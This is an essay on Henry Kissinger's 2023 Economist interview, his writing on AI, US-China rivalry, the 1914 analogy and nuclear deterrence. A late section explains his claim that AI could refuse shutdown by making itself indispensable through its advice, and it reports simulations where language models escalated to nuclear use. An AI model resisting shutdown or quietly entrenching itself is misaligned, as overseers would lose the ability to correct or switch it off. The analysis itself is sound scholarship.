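# Henry Kissinger's 2023 Economist interview on artificial intelligence and world order

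## The interview and how Kissinger came to write about AI

In May 2023 The Economist published a long interview with Henry Kissinger, the former United States secretary of state, who turned 100 on May 27th. He warned that the United States and China were heading for a confrontation and that artificial intelligence (AI) made it more dangerous, and he urged the two governments to talk.

Kissinger began as a scholar of 19th-century diplomacy. His Harvard dissertation, which became his first book, *A World Restored*, examined how the Austrian statesman Klemens von Metternich helped rebuild the European order after the Napoleonic Wars. He served as national security adviser from 1969 to 1975 and as secretary of state from 1973 to 1977, under Presidents Richard Nixon and Gerald Ford. He negotiated the opening to China and pursued détente, an easing of tension with the Soviet Union that led in 1972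 to the first agreed limits on the two countries' nuclear arsenals. His critics fault him for the secret bombing of Cambodia and his support for military rulers such as Augusto Pinochet in Chile. He died in November 2023, six months after the interview.

The Economist's journalists spent more than eight hours with Kissinger, according to the notes to *Kissinger on avoiding world war*, a podcast about the conversation that the magazine's editor-in-chief, Zanny Minton Beddoes, hosted with her deputy, Edward Carr. The Economist published the interview on 17 May 2023. It covered China, Taiwan, the war in Ukraine, India, Japan, American politics and AI. In *Henry Kissinger says the U.S. and China…*, Tristan Bove (2023) reported for Fortune that Kissinger, after years of arguing against Ukraine's entry into NATO, now reluctantly supported letting it join once the war ended.

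### The ideas his argument assumes

In the interview, Kissinger took for granted a few ideas about relations between states that he had worked with since the 1950s. A world order is the rules and the distribution of power that states accept as the basis of their relations. In his book *World Order* (2014), he held that an order needs both a balance of power and legitimacy. Power is balanced when no country is strong enough to impose its will on the others. By legitimacy he meant that the major powers all accept the rules and limits of their rivalry. Shared rules keep most disputes within bounds, and when a state breaks the rules, the others need enough strength to restrain it.

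Legitimacy in this sense requires the major powers to agree on workable arrangements and on the aims a state may pursue. It has little to do with justice, as Kissinger had already pointed out in *A World Restored*, and the powers need not approve of one another's governments. A democracy and a one-party state can therefore belong to the same legitimate order, which is why he could hope for one that included China under its existing government.

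Under mutually assured destruction, each side can destroy the other even after being attacked first, so neither can expect to gain by starting a nuclear war. Kissinger told The Economist that this condition, together with AI, set the present rivalry apart from earlier ones, in which war had been inevitable.

This view is in some tension with his early work. In *A World Restored* he warned that when states make avoiding war their first aim, they put themselves at the mercy of the most ruthless among them. In 2023 he said of conflict under mutually assured destruction that "you owe it morally to your society to avoid it". The two positions are compatible if a country avoids war while staying strong enough to resist pressure, and he did want the United States to stay strong. But even in the nuclear age, a government known to do almost anything to avoid war is still open to threats.

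### From a lecture on Go to *The Age of AI*

Kissinger's first quarrel with the technology industry was about search engines. In an interview for TIME's *Henry Kissinger's Last Crusade* (2021), he recalled his fear that a single company could supply the public with information and adjust it to what people wanted or found plausible. He had called Google a threat to civilisation. Eric Schmidt, who led Google as chief executive and then as executive chairman, invited him to meet the people who worked on its algorithms. Kissinger was still afraid after the meeting, but it led to a friendship with Schmidt.

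Kissinger next took up AI, more or less by accident. At a Bilderberg meeting, a private annual conference of European and American politicians and executives, he was trying to avoid a lecture on the subject when Schmidt, standing in the doorway, urged him to go back in. The lecturer described a program that was learning the board game Go. Its engineers gave it the basic rules, and it played a huge number of games against itself, adjusting its algorithms after its mistakes, until it played better than they did. Kissinger told this story in December 2021 at the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology*.

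For the date of the lecture, 2015 fits the evidence better than 2016, the year TIME gives. Kissinger wrote in 2018 that he had heard it three years earlier, when the program had yet to challenge international champions. That program, AlphaGo, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, before that year's Bilderberg meeting in June. DW reported in 2015 that AI was on that year's agenda, and The Local listed Kissinger and Schmidt among the expected guests.

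After the lecture, Kissinger arranged informal discussions with people from technology and the humanities, and in June 2018 he published his conclusions in *How the Enlightenment Ends*, an essay in The Atlantic. He wrote that the printing press had allowed the search for empirical knowledge to displace religious doctrine, and that the Enlightenment began with philosophical insights spread by a new technology. He saw the reverse with AI, where engineers had produced a technology that might come to dominate human life but nobody had a philosophy to guide it.

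Kissinger had three worries about AI. First, an AI system might misread its instructions because it lacks context, as happened with Tay, a chatbot that was meant to make friendly conversation but produced racist abuse. Second, AI might change how people think and what they value. Human players had used Go to learn strategies for other parts of life, whereas AlphaGo played only to win. Third, AI might reach its goals in ways nobody could explain, leaving societies unable to interpret the world they live in. He asked the American government to consider a presidential commission of "eminent thinkers" on AI.

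Kissinger's essay mistakenly separated AI from ordinary automation by saying that automation deals with means while AI "establishes its own objectives". The engineers behind AlphaGo and the chess program AlphaZero, which he also discussed, set the objective of winning in advance, and the programs found the moves on their own. His worries still stand, because each of them needs only a machine that pursues a human goal by means no human foresaw. By 2021 he was describing the problem in nearly those terms, telling TIME that a commander might order an AI weapon to strike one target and the weapon might choose another that met the criteria better.

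The 2018 essay says little about war between great powers. The Atlantic's *The Metamorphosis* (August 2019), the first essay Kissinger wrote with Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher, turned to nuclear strategy and suggested that AI might destabilise nuclear détente. It also called the AI revolution "unstoppable" and said that attempts to halt it would cede the future to people with more courage. Kissinger had taken the same position that April in the Bush Center's *Henry Kissinger on Artificial Intelligence, Authoritarianism, and Hope* (2019), where he described himself as a newcomer to the field and said that there was no longer an opportunity to abolish AI. This argument works against one country stopping alone, but it is much weaker against rivals agreeing to stop together, and Kissinger's later proposals all concern what rivals might agree on.

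Kissinger linked AI to the rivalry with China in the spring of 2021. In *Henry Kissinger on the political consequences of the pandemic…*, an interview for the German newspaper Die Welt, Mathias Döpfner suggested that China might win the AI race because its government collects so much personal data. Kissinger denied that China was bound to come out ahead, and he wanted the United States to keep performing at a high level. But he thought a key objective was to prevent the competition from becoming "an all-out AI conflict". In his view, both sides might in theory be able to win, but neither should try, and they should limit the contest by "some kind of understanding". He also objected to Americans who wanted to confront China over its internal politics, because he expected that to produce the greatest possible resistance. In line with his old idea of legitimacy, he thought the two powers had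 to agree on limits to their rivalry, but that China did not have to change its internal politics first.

Kissinger did not say what the understanding would contain. "I'm laying out a task, not a detailed program," he told Döpfner. He gave more detail only in an article he wrote with the political scientist Graham Allison in October 2023, after the Economist interview.

Around the same time, Kissinger told the McCain Institute's Sedona Forum that advances in nuclear technology and AI had multiplied the danger of the Cold War years, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US-China tensions threaten global ‘colossal’ dangers, warns Kissinger* (2021). The South China Morning Post's *Kissinger warns China and US to guard against all-out artificial intelligence conflict* reported that both American parties increasingly agreed on tougher action against Beijing, which had made old China hands like him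 less relevant in Washington. Zhu Feng, a professor of international relations at Nanjing University, told the paper that Kissinger still had influence and that his call to manage the US-China relationship was practical and necessary.

*The Age of AI* (Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher, 2021) followed in November and gathered the earlier themes into 272 pages. It grew out of small seminars that Schmidt organised every three or four weeks. The three authors then met every Sunday afternoon for a year. One of their main examples is halicin, an antibiotic that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology discovered with the help of AI. The researchers had one network generate candidate compounds and a second grade them by how much they differed from existing antibiotics. The drug appears to work well, but, as Kissinger stressed at the Council on Foreign Relations, the scientists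 could not say why. He saw this as the break with the Enlightenment, in which each step of an argument had supported the next.

The book added recommendations, which Kissinger summarised for the Council: a national group of leading people should study the uncertainties that AI creates, companies should examine the implications of what they produce, and governments should begin a dialogue about the new threats that each was developing on its own. As a precedent, he had in mind the regular meetings where professors at Harvard, MIT and Caltech discussed how to deal with nuclear weapons when they were new. He said the idea of arms control came out of those meetings. He saw nothing comparable for AI inside the United States, and not even the beginning of it between the United States and China.

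Reviewers disagreed about how much *The Age of AI* achieved. The political scientist Joseph Nye (2021) found it fascinating. John Sutherlin (2023), writing in the American military journal Joint Force Quarterly, complained of a "nebulous description of a decades-old issue" and of thin research that left too many questions open. The complaint has some force, because when a questioner at the Council asked how American policy could advance democratic values in AI, Kissinger replied that he did not yet know how to approach the subject.

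### The state of things in May 2023

By the autumn of 2022 Kissinger was calling AI the new frontier of arms control. David Ignatius reported in *Why Artificial Intelligence is Now a Primary Concern for Henry Kissinger* that Kissinger warned at Washington National Cathedral on 16 November that unless the leading powers found ways to limit AI's reach, "it is simply a mad race for some catastrophe". Two weeks later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which drew wide public attention to a subject that had occupied Kissinger for seven years.

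Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher published *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution* in The Wall Street Journal on 24 February 2023. The essay repeated the contrast with the Enlightenment. To test ChatGPT, they asked it for six references on Kissinger's thoughts about technology. The articles it listed were plausible, but all were made up except one, which had a real title and the wrong date. The essay also took up a political question that Kissinger had not addressed in 2018. Because the most capable models cost so much to train and run, the three men expected a few superpowers to control them, at least at first, and asked what would happen if nobody could completely control the technology.

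On 7 May, ten days before The Economist published, CBS broadcast an interview in which Kissinger told the journalist Ted Koppel that the speed of AI would make it "problematical in crisis situations". Bove, in *Henry Kissinger says he wants to call attention to the dangers of A.I.* (2023), quoted him as saying that he was trying to call attention to the importance of AI, as he had done for nuclear weapons. The comparison needs qualifying, because in *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy* (1957) he had also argued that the United States should prepare to fight limited nuclear wars. Kissinger himself distinguished AI from earlier arms races, telling Koppel that strategists could once form plausible theories about how to prevail but could no longer do so with AI.

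Relations between the two countries were then at a low point. The Biden administration had kept Donald Trump's tariffs on Chinese goods, and the governments were at odds over Taiwan, the theft of American intellectual property and Xi Jinping's closeness to Vladimir Putin. In October 2022 Washington had restricted sales to China of the advanced chips that AI developers need and of the equipment for making them. Schmidt, speaking beside Kissinger at the Council on Foreign Relations, had called the Trump administration's earlier limits on China's access to the most advanced chip-making technology "a good decision".

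Public alarm about AI was rising too. In March 2023 more than a thousand technologists and scholars signed an open letter asking for a moratorium on developing advanced systems. Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of the field, left Google in part to speak freely about the dangers. He said the United States and China might cooperate on the threat from AI, as they might over nuclear war. In the week of the interview Schmidt said that the United States was only "slightly ahead" of China in AI, the same phrase he had used at the Council in December 2021.

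## Why Kissinger thought the United States and China could go to war

Kissinger thought the United States and China could go to war because each saw the other as a strategic danger and neither had much room to concede, least of all over Taiwan. He believed that any disturbance between two great powers in that position can lead to catastrophe, as one did in 1914. But he thought diplomacy could prevent a war because, in his view, China wanted power and respect, not world domination.

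### Mutual suspicion and the dispute over Taiwan

Kissinger said in the interview that the two countries had "convinced themselves that the other represents a strategic danger", as Bove reported. A month later, in Bloomberg's *Kissinger sees war over Taiwan likely unless US China back down* (2023), he added that each regarded the other as its biggest threat. The words "convinced themselves" suggest that he thought this suspicion was partly mistaken. The National Interest's *China and America* describes a precedent in Britain before 1914, a "perception spiral" in which liberal ideology helped to make Germany look implacably hostile and magnified the threat it posed.

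The two governments have the least room to compromise over Taiwan, a self-ruled democracy that Beijing claims as its own. Kissinger recalled that Mao Zedong told Nixon in 1972 that China could "wait 100 years" for the island, though it would ask for it someday. According to *South Korea deflects on US-China conflict*, a column for The Korea Herald (Lee, 2023), Kissinger believed that Trump overturned this understanding after only 50 years because he wanted to look tough and win trade concessions, and that Biden kept to Trump's policy.

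According to Re: Russia's *Realpolitik's creed* (2023), a summary of the interview, Kissinger did not expect either government to change its basic position on Taiwan, so he wanted them to go back to postponing the question. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Kissinger*, the United States would deploy troops carefully in the Pacific and avoid appearing to support Taiwanese independence.

In Lee's account, only Washington is to blame, but China had changed too. By 2021 its air force was flying hundreds of planes near Taiwan in a year, according to the South China Morning Post, and senior American officers believed that Beijing wanted to be able to seize the island, possibly as early as 2027. The original bargain also has critics. Taipei Times (2022) described it as a trade in which the United States would pull the Seventh Fleet out of the Taiwan Strait and start removing its forces from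 the island in return for Nixon's visit. New Lines Magazine's *The Diplomatic Subterfuge Behind the Dangerous Standoff in Taiwan* traces the present crisis to a policy "born in deception, misunderstanding and hubris". Mao's patience helped keep the peace for decades, but it only postponed the dispute, and the people of Taiwan had no part in the arrangement.

### The security dilemma

Suspicion can start an arms race that neither country wants. In what scholars of international relations call the security dilemma, steps that one state takes to be safe make another feel less safe, so both arm. The table below illustrates this with numbers that are not Kissinger's. Each country either holds back or arms, and each cell gives the value of the outcome to the United States and then to China. Higher numbers are better.

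| | China holds back | China arms |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **United States arms** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each country's best outcome is mutual restraint, and its worst is holding back while the other arms. If the United States expects China to hold back, it does better by holding back too, for a payoff of 4 instead of 3. If it expects China to arm, it does better by arming, for a payoff of 2 instead of 1. The same is true for China. The countries can therefore settle into mutual restraint or an arms race, depending on what each expects of the other.

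Let p be the probability the United States assigns to China holding back. Restraint is then worth 4p + 1(1 − p) to the United States and arming is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so restraint is the better choice when p is above one half. Inspections, regular talks and visible limits on deployments can all raise p. The race stops once both governments are confident enough that the other will hold back. They need more confidence when a mistake would do more harm. If holding back alone were worth −3 instead of 1, p would have to be above five-sixths.

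Now suppose that China prefers dominance and values being the only one to arm at 5. China then does better by arming, whatever the United States does, because it gets 5 instead of 4 if the United States does not arm and 2 instead of 1 if it does. The United States can foresee this, so it arms too, and both get 2 when they could have had 4. American assurances cannot stop this race, because China is not arming out of fear.

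So Kissinger's argument depends heavily on his premise about China's aims. Washington cannot observe those aims directly, and if it thinks China probably prefers dominance, it will arm even if it is wrong. Beijing has the same difficulty judging Washington's aims. ChinaTalk's *What's the Endgame for US-China?* argues that if Chinese leaders concluded that the United States sought total victory, they would have little reason for restraint.

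Military strength can encourage restraint in some cases where assurance cannot. If the United States can respond so fast that China gains little by arming alone, China's payoff from doing so drops from 5 to below the 4 it gets from mutual restraint, which becomes possible again. Kissinger wanted both strength and assurance. He told The Economist that peaceful coexistence was possible but not certain, so the United States needed a strong military. In 2021, the South China Morning Post reported, he said that America must prevent Chinese hegemony and would still have to coexist with a country of China's size afterwards.

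### What China wants

Kissinger did not think that China sought world domination "in a Hitlerian sense". According to Re: Russia's summary, he saw China's foreign policy as more Confucian than Communist and thought the country wanted to be recognized as an equal. He also expected fear of unrest at home to keep China's leaders from taking a gamble like Putin's invasion of Ukraine.

Rush Doshi (2021), who later worked on China policy in the Biden White House, argues in *The long game* that Beijing has been trying to displace the United States since 1989. He draws on a large collection of Communist Party documents, including memoirs and daily records of senior officials. In his account, Beijing began by quietly weakening American power over China, after the Tiananmen protests, the Gulf War and the Soviet collapse had made the United States look more threatening. When the 2008 financial crisis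 made America look weaker, China started building the foundations of its own dominance in Asia. It extended the effort to the whole world after Brexit and Trump's election in 2016. If it succeeded in Asia, American troops might leave Japan and South Korea, the American navy might leave the western Pacific, and Taiwan might come under Beijing's rule.

Doshi describes displacement short of war, which is consistent with what Kissinger said about Hitler. But Kissinger's remedy needs a China that prefers mutual restraint to dominance, and a country could be far less extreme than Hitler and still want to push the United States out of Asia. If Doshi is right, American assurances in the region would mostly help China do that.

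Kang, Wong and Chan (2025) defend a view close to Kissinger's in *What Does China Want?*. They studied 12,000 articles and hundreds of speeches by Xi Jinping, tracking the expressions "struggle", "rise of the East, decline of the West" and "no intention to replace the United States". They concluded that China is a status quo power whose leaders worry more about the survival of their regime than about expansion. They argue that China's main concerns go back at least to the 19th century and have not grown with its power.

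One objection is that states seldom announce a bid for hegemony. A reader commenting on Pekingnology's *What Does China Want?*, a newsletter post that reprinted the article's introduction, argued that China's official statements would probably look much the same whether or not it had such ambitions. The newsletter argues that Beijing teaches its peaceful aims to schoolchildren and party members, which makes it politically harder to act against those aims. This effect is probably modest, because the government can change what the schools teach.

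*International Security*, which had published the article, printed four letters in reply. In *Correspondence*, Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues (2026) raised two relevant objections. Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall argued that counting references to "the United States" misses the euphemisms Beijing usually uses when it attacks America. The other objection was that China takes more risks as its capabilities grow, even if its goals have stayed the same. Jamie Gruffydd-Jones (2026), in *Correspondence*, was friendlier and called the article a much-needed challenge to the consensus.

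In *China's Great Power Vision Comes into Focus*, Ryan Hass says Beijing wants a new order that spreads power more equally among states, takes it away from the liberal democracies and protects every government's right to rule its own people as it sees fit. The aim he describes goes beyond the status quo but falls short of conquest. Kissinger could have accepted much of it, since he never asked China to become a democracy. But in his terms, the disagreement over this order is about legitimacy, and he thought an order was safe only when the major powers accepted the same rules.

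Even if Kang and colleagues are right, the dispute over Taiwan remains dangerous. They list Taiwan among China's main concerns, and Pekingnology identifies it as the case where Beijing keeps the option of using force. The security dilemma, in which each country fears the other, explains only part of this dispute. Beijing also wants the island, and Washington does not want it taken by force. Assurances can make it easier for both governments to wait, which is all Kissinger asked of them, but cannot remove that conflict.

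### The comparison with 1914

Kissinger called the present "the classic pre-World War I situation", in which "any disturbance of the equilibrium can lead to catastrophic consequences". He had explained the comparison five months earlier in *How to avoid another world war* (Kissinger, 2022). In his account, Europe's leaders sleepwalked into a war that none of them would have entered had they foreseen its results. They had formed two sets of alliances whose mobilisation schedules linked their strategies, so a murder in Bosnia could lead Germany to attack Belgium, at the other end of Europe. The war was even harder to stop than to start. By August 1916 the main combatants were exploring ways to end it, but no compromise could justify their losses and nobody wanted to look weak.

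The best-known version of the comparison likens China to Imperial Germany and the United States to Britain. Chong and Hall argued in *The Lessons of 1914 for East Asia Today* (2014) that it misleads. Germany lay between France and Russia. Russia's army was already twice the size of Germany's and was about to grow by another third, so German leaders had a reason to fight before Russia became stronger. Britain depended on its navy for food and trade and saw the German fleet as a threat to its survival. Neither China nor the United States faces anything like that. Many Europeans also believed that nations were locked in a struggle in which only the fittest would survive, and great powers competed for colonies that only one of them could have. Anglo-German relations were improving by 1914, and during the July crisis German leaders greeted a false report of British neutrality with champagne.

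Most of this criticism doesn't affect Kissinger's comparison with 1914, because he was writing about alliances and timetables more than about a rising power and a declining one. Chong and Hall themselves drew lessons from 1914 for East Asia, warning governments about tangled security commitments, political pressure at home and repeated crises. France, for instance, was so afraid of losing Russia as an ally that it accepted the risk of a war over the Balkans. Kissinger's comparison is weaker on timetables. In 1914 generals believed that a delay of days could lose the war. Nothing in the dispute over Taiwan obviously requires such haste, though Kissinger expected the speed of AI to make crises harder to handle.

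The historian Odd Arne Westad has since defended the parallel. In Stimson Center's *Arne Westad* (2026), a podcast interview about the book *The Coming Storm*, Westad compared China with Imperial Germany and rejected a comparison with Nazi Germany. Imperial Germany alarmed its neighbours, but its territorial claims were small. This is close to Kissinger's remark about Hitler, but it makes that remark less comforting because Imperial Germany still ended up in a world war. Westad worries that China's leaders might use force over Taiwan or in the South China Sea because they expect the war to stay small, as leaders did before 1914.

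Westad's host, Peter Slezkine, answered that recent wars have stayed where they began. Russia and China have not joined the fighting in Iran, and the war in Ukraine has hardly crossed the country's borders. Westad replied that the Balkan Wars had looked just as contained until 1914. That is true, but many regional wars never spread, and we cannot judge from one that did how likely the next one is to spread. A reviewer for the Lowy Institute found Westad's parallels very broad. The Key Reporter's *The Coming Storm* pointed out that the analogy needs a modern equivalent of Austria-Hungary, the weak ally that pulled Germany into the war, and that Westad assigns this role to Russia. Westad offered the book as "a warning, not a prophecy", and Kissinger's comparison is best taken the same way, since it shows how a great war can start by accident but not how likely one is.

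### Nuclear weapons and trade

Mutually assured destruction is the largest difference between 1914 and now, and Kissinger recognized this. He told Bloomberg that wars between superpowers are "winnable only at costs that are out of proportion". Chong and Hall add that mutual fear between the United States and China is well below Cold War levels.

But the scholars they cite do not claim that nuclear weapons prevent limited wars or crises. A blockade of Taiwan or a clash at sea could begin because each government trusted the other to stop short of nuclear war. Deterrence makes either country much less likely to choose all-out war, but it does less to stop a smaller fight from growing into one.

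Trade is a weaker restraint. Britain and Germany had strong economic ties in 1914 and fought anyway. Unlike then, rising powers no longer need colonies to reach markets, and China has grown rich within the existing system. Kissinger warned that a war over Taiwan would do enormous damage to the world economy and set China back. However, Perry World House's *The Defensive Aggressor* describes China's "dual circulation" strategy, which links domestic and international markets, as an effort to manage economic vulnerability. The more this strategy succeeds, the less the threat of sanctions will deter China. Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Can the US and China Avoid the Mistakes of 1914?* warns that Beijing's wish for economic stability has limits, particularly over Taiwan.

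### Five to ten years

News reports agree that Kissinger spoke of five to ten years, but differ on what he said could happen in that time. Lee's column opens with a possible war over Taiwan within five to ten years, but later says the two countries have less than ten years to find a way to avoid a showdown. The Asia Business Daily put a third world war "Within 5 Years" in its headline, while its article also quotes Kissinger as wanting the countries to find a way to avoid war within five to ten. Re: Russia described the period as the time left to settle relations by diplomacy, after which events might become unmanageable.

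Kissinger's other statements fit better with the idea that he was describing the time left for diplomacy. In 2021 he told CNN that he did not expect an all-out attack on Taiwan "in, say, a 10-year period", though he thought China might take steps to weaken the island's autonomy. By June 2023 he was gloomier and told Bloomberg that "some military conflict is probable" on the current trajectory. But he immediately added that the trajectory must change, and said he was still undecided about how things would turn out. His forecast was conditional, and he gave no date for a war.

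Westad gave a similar timeframe in 2024, warning that the two countries seemed to be sleepwalking toward a confrontation over Taiwan "at some point within the next decade" (China-US Focus, *Time to wake up!*). None of these reports includes a calculation behind either man's figure, so both figures are best read as judgments of how urgent the problem is.

### Reactions in China and South Korea

The Chinese government responded the day after publication, when TASS, the Russian state news agency, asked its foreign ministry two questions about the interview. The ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin's Regular Press Conference on May 18, 2023* (2023) records both replies. Wang said expanding military groups was no way to make a region secure when asked about Kissinger's support for Ukraine's entry into NATO. On the path to great-power confrontation, he said the United States should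 "form a correct perception of China" and stop harming its sovereignty, security and development. He did not say whether Beijing shared Kissinger's fear of war.

Chinese state media were warmer. Global Times' *Kissinger's pragmatism and rationality are what US lacks most today* (2023), an editorial for his birthday, acknowledged that he had been severely criticized in the United States but offered his realism as a remedy for the "hotheaded politicians in Washington". A day later, in Global Times' *At 100, Kissinger still razor-sharp on China-US relations* (2023), the scholars Li Haidong and Lü Xiang praised him and doubted that the Biden administration would change course. Kissinger told Bloomberg that it was up to both governments to step back, but the newspaper directed that advice only at Washington.

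The political scientist Zheng Yongnian disagreed with Kissinger about the timetable. In China Daily's *Meetings with Kissinger show willingness to talk* (2023), Zheng reported Kissinger's worry that relations might slide toward war in five to ten years and added, "Of course we don't think so". Zheng granted that Western history supported this worry, but argued that neither country could bear the consequences of such a war. Kissinger agreed about the consequences, but thought countries could stumble into such wars anyway.

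In South Korea, Lee took the warning as a reason to plan. American troops based there would probably join a fight over Taiwan, and North Korea might use the chance to attack or provoke the South. Lee asked what the country would do if China struck Camp Humphreys, the American base on the coast facing China, or pressured Seoul beforehand to stay out. South Korean governments had avoided the subject. The American and South Korean presidents first mentioned Taiwan in a joint statement in May 2021, which only stressed the importance of peace in the strait. Kissinger had presented the danger as a matter for two powers, but in the cases Lee raised, South Korea could quickly be drawn into the war without having any say in it.

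### Critics of Kissinger himself

Other critics distrusted Kissinger himself. Ben Rhodes, a deputy national security adviser under Barack Obama, wrote after Kissinger's death that his foreign policy was "drained of concern for the human beings left in its wake", according to The Hill's *Ben Rhodes labels Kissinger a hypocrite*. Rhodes held him responsible for extending the Vietnam War into Cambodia and Laos. Political Wire's *Henry Kissinger, the Hypocrite* (2023) quotes Rhodes's complaint that Kissinger had led the way for former officials who build lucrative consulting businesses on their global contacts. These charges are serious, but they don't make a war over Taiwan less likely.

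His business in China bears more closely on his advice, because it gave him a reason to recommend good relations and to think well of China's intentions. On his 100th birthday, the China scholar Geremie Barmé called him a "profit-hungry geopolitical consultant" in China Heritage's *Xi Jinping’s Empire of Tedium* (2023). Barmé reprinted a passage by the journalist Christopher Hitchens on Kissinger Associates, the consulting firm that helped companies such as Heinz enter the Chinese market. Six months before the Tiananmen massacre of 1989, Kissinger set up an investment partnership, China Ventures, which took on only projects that had Beijing's full support. After the massacre he argued against sanctions. These interests make his personal word on what Chinese leaders want less reliable, but they don't refute his argument, most of which anyone can check without trusting him.

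The Washington Examiner's *Henry Kissinger's inflated reputation* attacked Kissinger from the right and traced China's military rise to the opening to China that he and Nixon made. If that is so, he misjudged where his own policy would lead. This is a reason for caution about his later judgment of China, but it does not show that he was wrong in 2023.

In *Humiliation and Normalization*, a review of Kissinger's book *On China*, the historian Jeffrey Wasserstrom (2011) complained that Kissinger treated the Chinese as a single people with a unique and unchanging way of thinking about strategy, and that he relied on decades-old scholarship for the period before the 20th century. Kissinger did something similar in 2023 when he explained Chinese policy by Confucian tradition. If China behaves much as other countries do, its traditions are a poor guide to what it will want as it grows stronger.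 Westad told Slezkine that most historians of China have never quite believed in a specially peaceful Chinese civilisation, and that the country's size on the map is a reason to doubt it. Kissinger's premise about China's aims may still be right, but it needs better support than Confucian tradition, such as evidence of what Beijing does as its power grows.

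## Why he thought an AI race threatened world order

Kissinger thought AI would give the United States and China new ways to harm each other, make crises between them harder to manage, and perhaps escape their control. News reports of the interview don't distinguish between these dangers, although AI is a weapon in some of them, a source of advice to governments in others, and in the most extreme case a system that acts outside anyone's control.

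### What he claimed

According to Lee's column, Kissinger told The Economist that "every adversary is 100 percent vulnerable" in "a world of unprecedented destructiveness". Here he treats AI as a weapon, or as something that makes other weapons more effective. He seems to have meant that countries now have to fear more kinds of attack, since the United States and the Soviet Union could already destroy each other half a century ago, under mutually assured destruction. Six days after the interview appeared, Kissinger told the Economic Club of New York that with new technology "geography no longer protects because distance no longer matters". He did not mention AI in that passage, but he was again worried about targets that nobody can defend.

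He also said that "machines could impose global pestilence or other pandemics", as Bove reported. The remark doesn't specify whether a government or terrorist group would use AI as a weapon to design the germ, or an AI system would do it unprompted and beyond anyone's control. The threat of retaliation can deter a government, but it would do little to deter a small group with no territory and nothing to deter a computer program. A pandemic would also spread to the attacker's own people, so Washington and Beijing both have reason to prevent one despite their rivalry.

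His most unusual claim was that AI was now within reach of a point where "the machines can refuse to be shut off". Once the machines recognised this possibility, he said, "they can build it into their advice prior to the contingency". AI would thus gain its power to act by first serving as an adviser. Suppose a government relies on an AI system to interpret its radar and satellite data, and the system recommends closing the older manual network to save money. If officials wanted to switch the system off years later, they would find that this left the country with no way to interpret the data, even though the system had never disobeyed an order.

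An AI system could have a reason to avoid shutdown without feeling fear or wanting to live, because being turned off would stop it from reaching almost any goal. People could therefore lose control of AI systems gradually and with official approval, until they could no longer correct them or switch them off.

Kissinger's claim that AI and mutually assured destruction together set this rivalry apart from earlier ones is harder to interpret, because AI could affect the risk of war in two ways. If it made war more destructive, governments would have another reason to keep the peace. But he also thought it would make crises harder to control, and a government that badly wants to avoid war can still lose control of events, as he believed Europe's leaders did in 1914.

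### Why nuclear deterrence may not carry over

World order in Kissinger's sense needs a balance of power and accepted limits. AI weakens the conditions that eventually made both possible with nuclear weapons. Each superpower knew roughly what weapons the other had, knew whom to hold responsible for an attack, and could expect the situation to last long enough to negotiate about it.

Governments can count warheads, or at least the silos, bombers and submarines that carry them. An AI model is a file of numbers that its owner can easily copy, and outsiders cannot tell how many copies exist. Even its developers may not know everything it can do. Hinton said in 2023 that AI was much easier to develop in secret than nuclear weapons, according to Bove. Large data centres are harder to hide, but they indicate only how much computing power a country has, not what its models can do. A government that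 cannot measure its rival's strength will tend to assume the worst, which worsens the security dilemma.

Nuclear weapons belong to states, and deterrence is a threat one state makes to another. Private companies build the most capable AI models and sell access to millions of people, and some developers publish their models for anyone to download. After an attack with a stolen or published model, the victim might not know whom to punish. Even if it did, the culprit might be a criminal group in a country whose government had no part in the attack.

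Finally, AI models improve within months, while warheads change slowly. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained that they had to update their international report on AI safety early because the field was moving too fast for a yearly one. Suppose one country is six months ahead of the other. If capability doubles every five years, the leader is only about 7 percent more capable. If it doubles every six months, the leader is twice as capable. Fast progress makes a small lead look decisive, and it soon makes any agreement about existing models out of date.

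Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher gave a fuller version of this reasoning in *The Age of AI*. They argued that few technologies combine civilian uses, easy spread and the capacity for enormous damage. Nuclear technology has civilian uses and is enormously destructive, but it spreads slowly because it needs scarce materials and large plants. AI, they thought, has all three properties. Soliman (2023), in *Henry Kissinger’s Latest Intellectual Conquest*, says the book tries to show that AI changes military strategy and doctrine as well as improving existing weapons. If a program finds strategies that its own commanders cannot explain, as AlphaGo did in the game of Go, the enemy will find them even harder to understand.

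All this makes a good case that countries could not deter AI attacks with AI weapons the way they deter nuclear attacks with nuclear weapons, but it does not show that nuclear deterrence itself will fail. As long as a country's missile submarines survive, anyone who attacks it with AI still risks nuclear retaliation. AI would change that if it could find the submarines or cut their communications, or if a leader merely believed it could. Otherwise, the attacks that nuclear weapons would fail to deter are those too small or too anonymous for a nuclear threat to be believable.

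### AI as an adviser in a nuclear crisis

Kissinger's worry about the speed of AI in a crisis has some support among researchers. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) argues that AI's ability to act fast and without emotion, which looks like a strength, may be a weakness in a crisis. It also describes an earlier war game in which every model tended to build up arms and none de-escalated over the course of the simulation.

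In the most detailed experiment, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), the strategist Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models play the leaders of two nuclear powers in a crisis. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an action and then chose one, which could differ from the one announced. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a choice with a more violent one to imitate an accident, and only the side that had the accident knew about it.

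The table gives the share of its games in which each model reached each level of escalation.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, according to King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026). All-out war was rare. Only Gemini chose it deliberately, and only once, while GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the accident rule pushed its already extreme choices to the maximum. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of nuclear threats and strikes.

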